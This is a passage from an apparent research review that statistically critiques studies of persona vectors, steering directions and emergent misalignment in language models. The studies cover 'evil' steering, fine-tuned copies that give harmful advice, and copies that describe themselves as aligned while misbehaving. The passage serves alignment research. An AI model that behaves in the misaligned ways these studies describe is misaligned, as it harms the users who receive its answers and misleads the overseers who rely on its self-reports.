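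The paper's controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary vector of the same size would have worked. At five checkpoints, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random directions and of directions extracted from randomly flipped labels. But there were only three draws of each kind, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. A label-flipped direction also points against the trait as often as towards it, so the average effect of three draws can be near zero even if individual draws steer strongly.

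The natural baseline for the cosine of .3 is the cosine between vectors for different traits. "Evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel during training, so an early "evil" vector might be as close to the final "impolite" vector as to the final "evil" one. If so, the .3 would reflect hostility in general. Computing the cosine between every early vector and every final one would settle this without new extractions.

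Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, and the results only partly match those from OLMo-3. Persona vectors again exist at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through training, and become more like the final ones over time. They drift less than in OLMo-3, perhaps because the first checkpoint comes later. Early vectors for "impolite" and "sycophantic" mostly still steer the chat model. But for "evil", the easiest trait to steer in OLMo-3, vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens have almost no effect on it.

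### Three ways of eliciting "evil"

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors, one each from descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosines between these vectors were below .5 in both Apertus and OLMo-3. When different judges filtered the two formats being compared, three of the cosines in OLMo-3 were .43, .47 and .48.

They then steered the models with each vector on prompts in each format. The table gives the average effect on a 100-point "evil" score, with the standard deviation across answers. Without steering, OLMo-3 scored between 1 and 2.

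| Model and source of vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, descriptions | 11.2 ± 26.5 | 21.5 ± 31.2 | 6.7 ± 22.7 |
| OLMo-3, dialogues | 8.8 ± 26.1 | 18.8 ± 29.3 | 3.7 ± 18.2 |
| OLMo-3, stories | 7.7 ± 21.8 | 25.5 ± 35.2 | 5.8 ± 19.9 |
| OLMo-3, all three pooled | 9.0 ± 24.9 | 20.1 ± 28.7 | 8.3 ± 25.7 |
| Apertus, descriptions | 25.9 ± 32.0 | 14.5 ± 25.3 | 14.8 ± 28.0 |
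| Apertus, dialogues | 12.7 ± 25.4 | 18.6 ± 26.4 | 5.3 ± 17.0 |
| Apertus, stories | 23.0 ± 29.9 | 11.1 ± 22.1 | 21.3 ± 28.7 |
| Apertus, all three pooled | 21.2 ± 31.6 | 15.6 ± 25.4 | 16.5 ± 28.5 |

In OLMo-3, every combination has a significant effect except the dialogue vector on stories (p = .064). The standard deviations are larger than the averages because steering turns some answers thoroughly evil and leaves most unchanged.

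With so much variation, the table can't show that the vectors are equally effective. Each cell has 200 answers, ten for each of 20 prompts. On descriptions, OLMo-3's description vector outperforms its story vector by 3.5 points. Even if all the answers were independent, the 90% interval for that difference would run from about −0.5 to 7.5 points. That interval includes zero and extends past an equivalence margin of 2.2 points (a fifth of the description vector's effect), so the result shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

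In Apertus, some of the differences are too large to be chance. On stories, the story vector has an effect of 21.3 points and the dialogue vector only 5.3. Each of the three vectors works better in its own format than the other two do, so part of each seems to be tied to the format. OLMo-3 doesn't show this pattern with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used DeepSeek for both the filtering and the scoring, the dialogue vector became the best on dialogues, scoring 47.8 against about 33 for the other two.

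All three vectors had the same length in OLMo-3, but the description vector made the text less coherent. Its answers had an average coherence score of 56, compared with 71 for the dialogue vector and 72 for the story vector. If the strengths were adjusted so that all three reduced coherence equally, the story vector might well be the most effective.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that each format brings out different facets of one trait. They sorted the steered answers into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm for an ideal, and sadism. In OLMo-3, harm as a means was the most common kind with every vector. The description vector produced more wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism. The facets may be real in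 each model, but the same format does not bring out the same facet in both. The human check of the sorting was small, with only two true examples of wounded pride.

The other reading is that these are different directions whose effects overlap. One component could be common to all three vectors and do all the steering, while the rest of each vector reflects the format and the worked examples in the prompt. The cosines leave plenty of room for this. If three unit vectors have pairwise cosines of $c$, each has a cosine of

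$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2c}{3}}$$

with their average. For $c$ = .46 this is .80. Three vectors that look like failed replications of one another can therefore each be close to a common core.

If only the core mattered, steering with it at full length should work about 1/.80, or 1.25, times as well as steering with a single vector. In OLMo-3, the pooled vector's average effect was 12.4 points, only about 1.07 times the single vectors' average of 11.6. But pooling is a poor way to find the core here, because 72% of the description examples passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. If each format started with the same number of prompts, descriptions supply nearly two thirds of the pooled examples.

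One test would be to average the three unit vectors, which weights them equally, and then steer with the average and, separately, with what remains of each vector after removing the average. The remainders are facets of evil if they make the model evil in different ways, and by-products of the format if they only change the style of the text. Until someone runs this test, a common core plus format effects seems more likely, because it also explains why each vector works best in its own format in Apertus. The steering results alone can't identify the core because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath point out, several directions can have the same effect.

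The pass rates also mean that noise may explain part of the low cosines. With 100 prompts, a 14% pass rate leaves about 14 examples for the dialogue vector. With that many examples, the expected split-half cosine would be about .9 for a behaviour as consistent as refusal, but only .37 for one whose vector needs 150 pairs to stabilise, like the slower ones in Braun's study. The true cosines could therefore be well above .5. For each format, the two judges' vectors had a cosine of .93 or more. This would rule out most of the noise if each judge had scored a separate set of replies, but not if both scored the same ones.

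### Difference of means and logistic regression

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used two formulas to extract directions from the same examples. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B reply under opposite system prompts (compassionate and dismissive, or honest and dishonest) and averaged the activations over each reply. From these averages they computed a difference-of-means direction and the weights of a logistic regression, a classifier that predicts which prompt a reply came from. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions for compassion was .99 in Llama and .98 in Qwen, and for honesty it was .94 in Llama and .80 in Qwen.

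Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap. Honest and dishonest replies are harder to tell apart in Qwen's activations, so the classifier turns away from the line between the two means to separate them better. The algebra of logistic regression supports this. With the usual penalty on large weights, the solution satisfies

$$w = C\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for reply $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a dishonest one, $p_i$ is the classifier's predicted probability that the reply is honest, and $C$ sets how weak the penalty is. The classifier's constant term makes the factors $y_i - p_i$ add up to zero. The weights are therefore proportional to a difference between two weighted means, in which the replies that the classifier finds hardest count most. If all replies are equally hard, the result is exactly the difference of means.

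A cosine of .99 between these two methods is therefore not very surprising, and it isn't evidence that either direction would replicate on new examples, because both contain the same sampling errors. Said and colleagues found that a classifier's weights can be much less stable than a difference of means when the examples change. Qwen's honesty directions have a cosine of .8, so a step of length 1 along one moves the activation .8 along the other and .6 perpendicular to it. Herbster and colleagues steered with the classifier's direction. Steering with each direction at the same dose would show whether the perpendicular part matters.

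They also used the honesty direction from the original Llama model to steer a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%, and steering raised it to 75% or 79%, depending on the method. They conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The result shows that the old direction still works, but it might work nearly as well if the honesty direction had rotated by 30 degrees, because the two would still have a cosine of .87. Extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned copy and comparing it with the original would measure the rotation.

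### Misalignment directions in fine-tuned copies

That copy is an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a difference-of-means direction for misaligned behaviour from several such copies, each trained on a different dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were above .8 in all but four layers. It also notes that all the copies were made by applying small, low-rank updates to the same released model. The result therefore shows replication across datasets but doesn't test it across independently trained models.

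In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on harmful advice, on code with security holes, and on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code without changing their content.

| Starting model | Training data of the two copies | Mean cosine |
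|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | .18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | .80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | .46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −.12 |

The high similarity holds between datasets written as advice or chat, but largely disappears when one of them is code. The most informative comparison is between medical advice and the same advice written as code, because only the format differs.

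Noise could have lowered that .46 cosine. Changing the format of the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, so directions from the copies that gave fewer such answers may be based on a weaker contrast. If the split-half cosines were .50 for the code copy and .95 for the advice copy, the corrected cosine would be .67. The same correction would not turn the cosines of −.04 and −.12 into matches at any plausible noise ceiling.

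The behavioural test supports the same conclusion. The Olmo copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28%. If the second direction were merely noisy, removing it should have changed little. A comparison with random directions would show how unusual the increase is. Because the measure counts only coherent answers, it would also help to know whether removing the direction changed coherence.

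Even the cosines near .8 need a reference point. Copies of one model share their coordinates, so a small fine-tune probably changes most directions very little. To test this, one could extract a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal writing, from each copy. If the formality directions have a cosine of .98 between copies, then .8 for misalignment means that the dataset affects the direction. Cosines between misalignment and other unpleasant traits, such as rudeness, would provide a baseline for related but distinct traits.

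Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that models with similar harmful behaviour can describe themselves differently. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B. The three trained on financial, medical and extreme-sports advice identified themselves as the misaligned one of two AI systems in at least 96% of trials. The three trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned system, although the security and legal models gave harmful answers about as often as the first three. The difference between code and advice can't fully explain this split, since the security and legal datasets also consist of advice.

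In a preliminary analysis, a classifier for harmful answers trained on one copy also worked on the others. The directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every copy, so the copies may share a direction for harm without sharing an "evil" persona.

Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. In their fine-tuned copies, the further a prompt was from the training data in activation space, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −.75 across four models. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil instead, the average correlation was −.08. But in Olmo the correlation with the prompted persona was −.66, about the same as with fine-tuning, so the contrast doesn't hold for every model. The direct test would be to measure the cosine between a persona vector for "evil" and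 the misalignment direction of a fine-tuned copy.

### Crosscoder features and persona vectors

The closest published comparison uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for two models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They looked for features specific to the fine-tuned copy and found one that controls misalignment. Adding it to the original model caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copy reduced misbehaviour, though this effect was weaker. They then measured the feature's cosine similarity with persona vectors extracted by Chen and colleagues' method, which was .171 for a toxic persona and .175 for a refusal persona.

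These are failures by any of the usual thresholds. Kassem and colleagues note that earlier work found cosines near .4 and suggest that their feature combines several kinds of misbehaviour that other methods separate. Conversely, a persona vector may combine many features. If it consisted of 34 perpendicular features in equal parts, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{34}$, or .17. A feature can therefore be part of a persona vector even when their cosine is this low.

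The value is more than twice the cosine of about .07 expected for the best of 17,920 random candidates in 3,584 dimensions. But if the features occupied only about 670 effective dimensions, chance alone would produce .17. The ranking is better evidence, because Kassem and colleagues had chosen the feature for its specificity to the fine-tuned copy and its steering effect, and it then turned out to have the highest cosine with the persona vectors of all the features. If every feature had been equally likely to come first, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 18,000.

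However, the feature is as close to refusal as to toxicity, so the match is not specific to one persona. Comparing the feature with vectors for 50 other traits would show whether it is close to persona vectors in general. Steering with the feature and with the toxic persona vector at matched strength would show whether they cause the same misbehaviour. On unrelated prompts, the feature made the models propose speculative investments, which a toxicity vector would be unlikely to cause.
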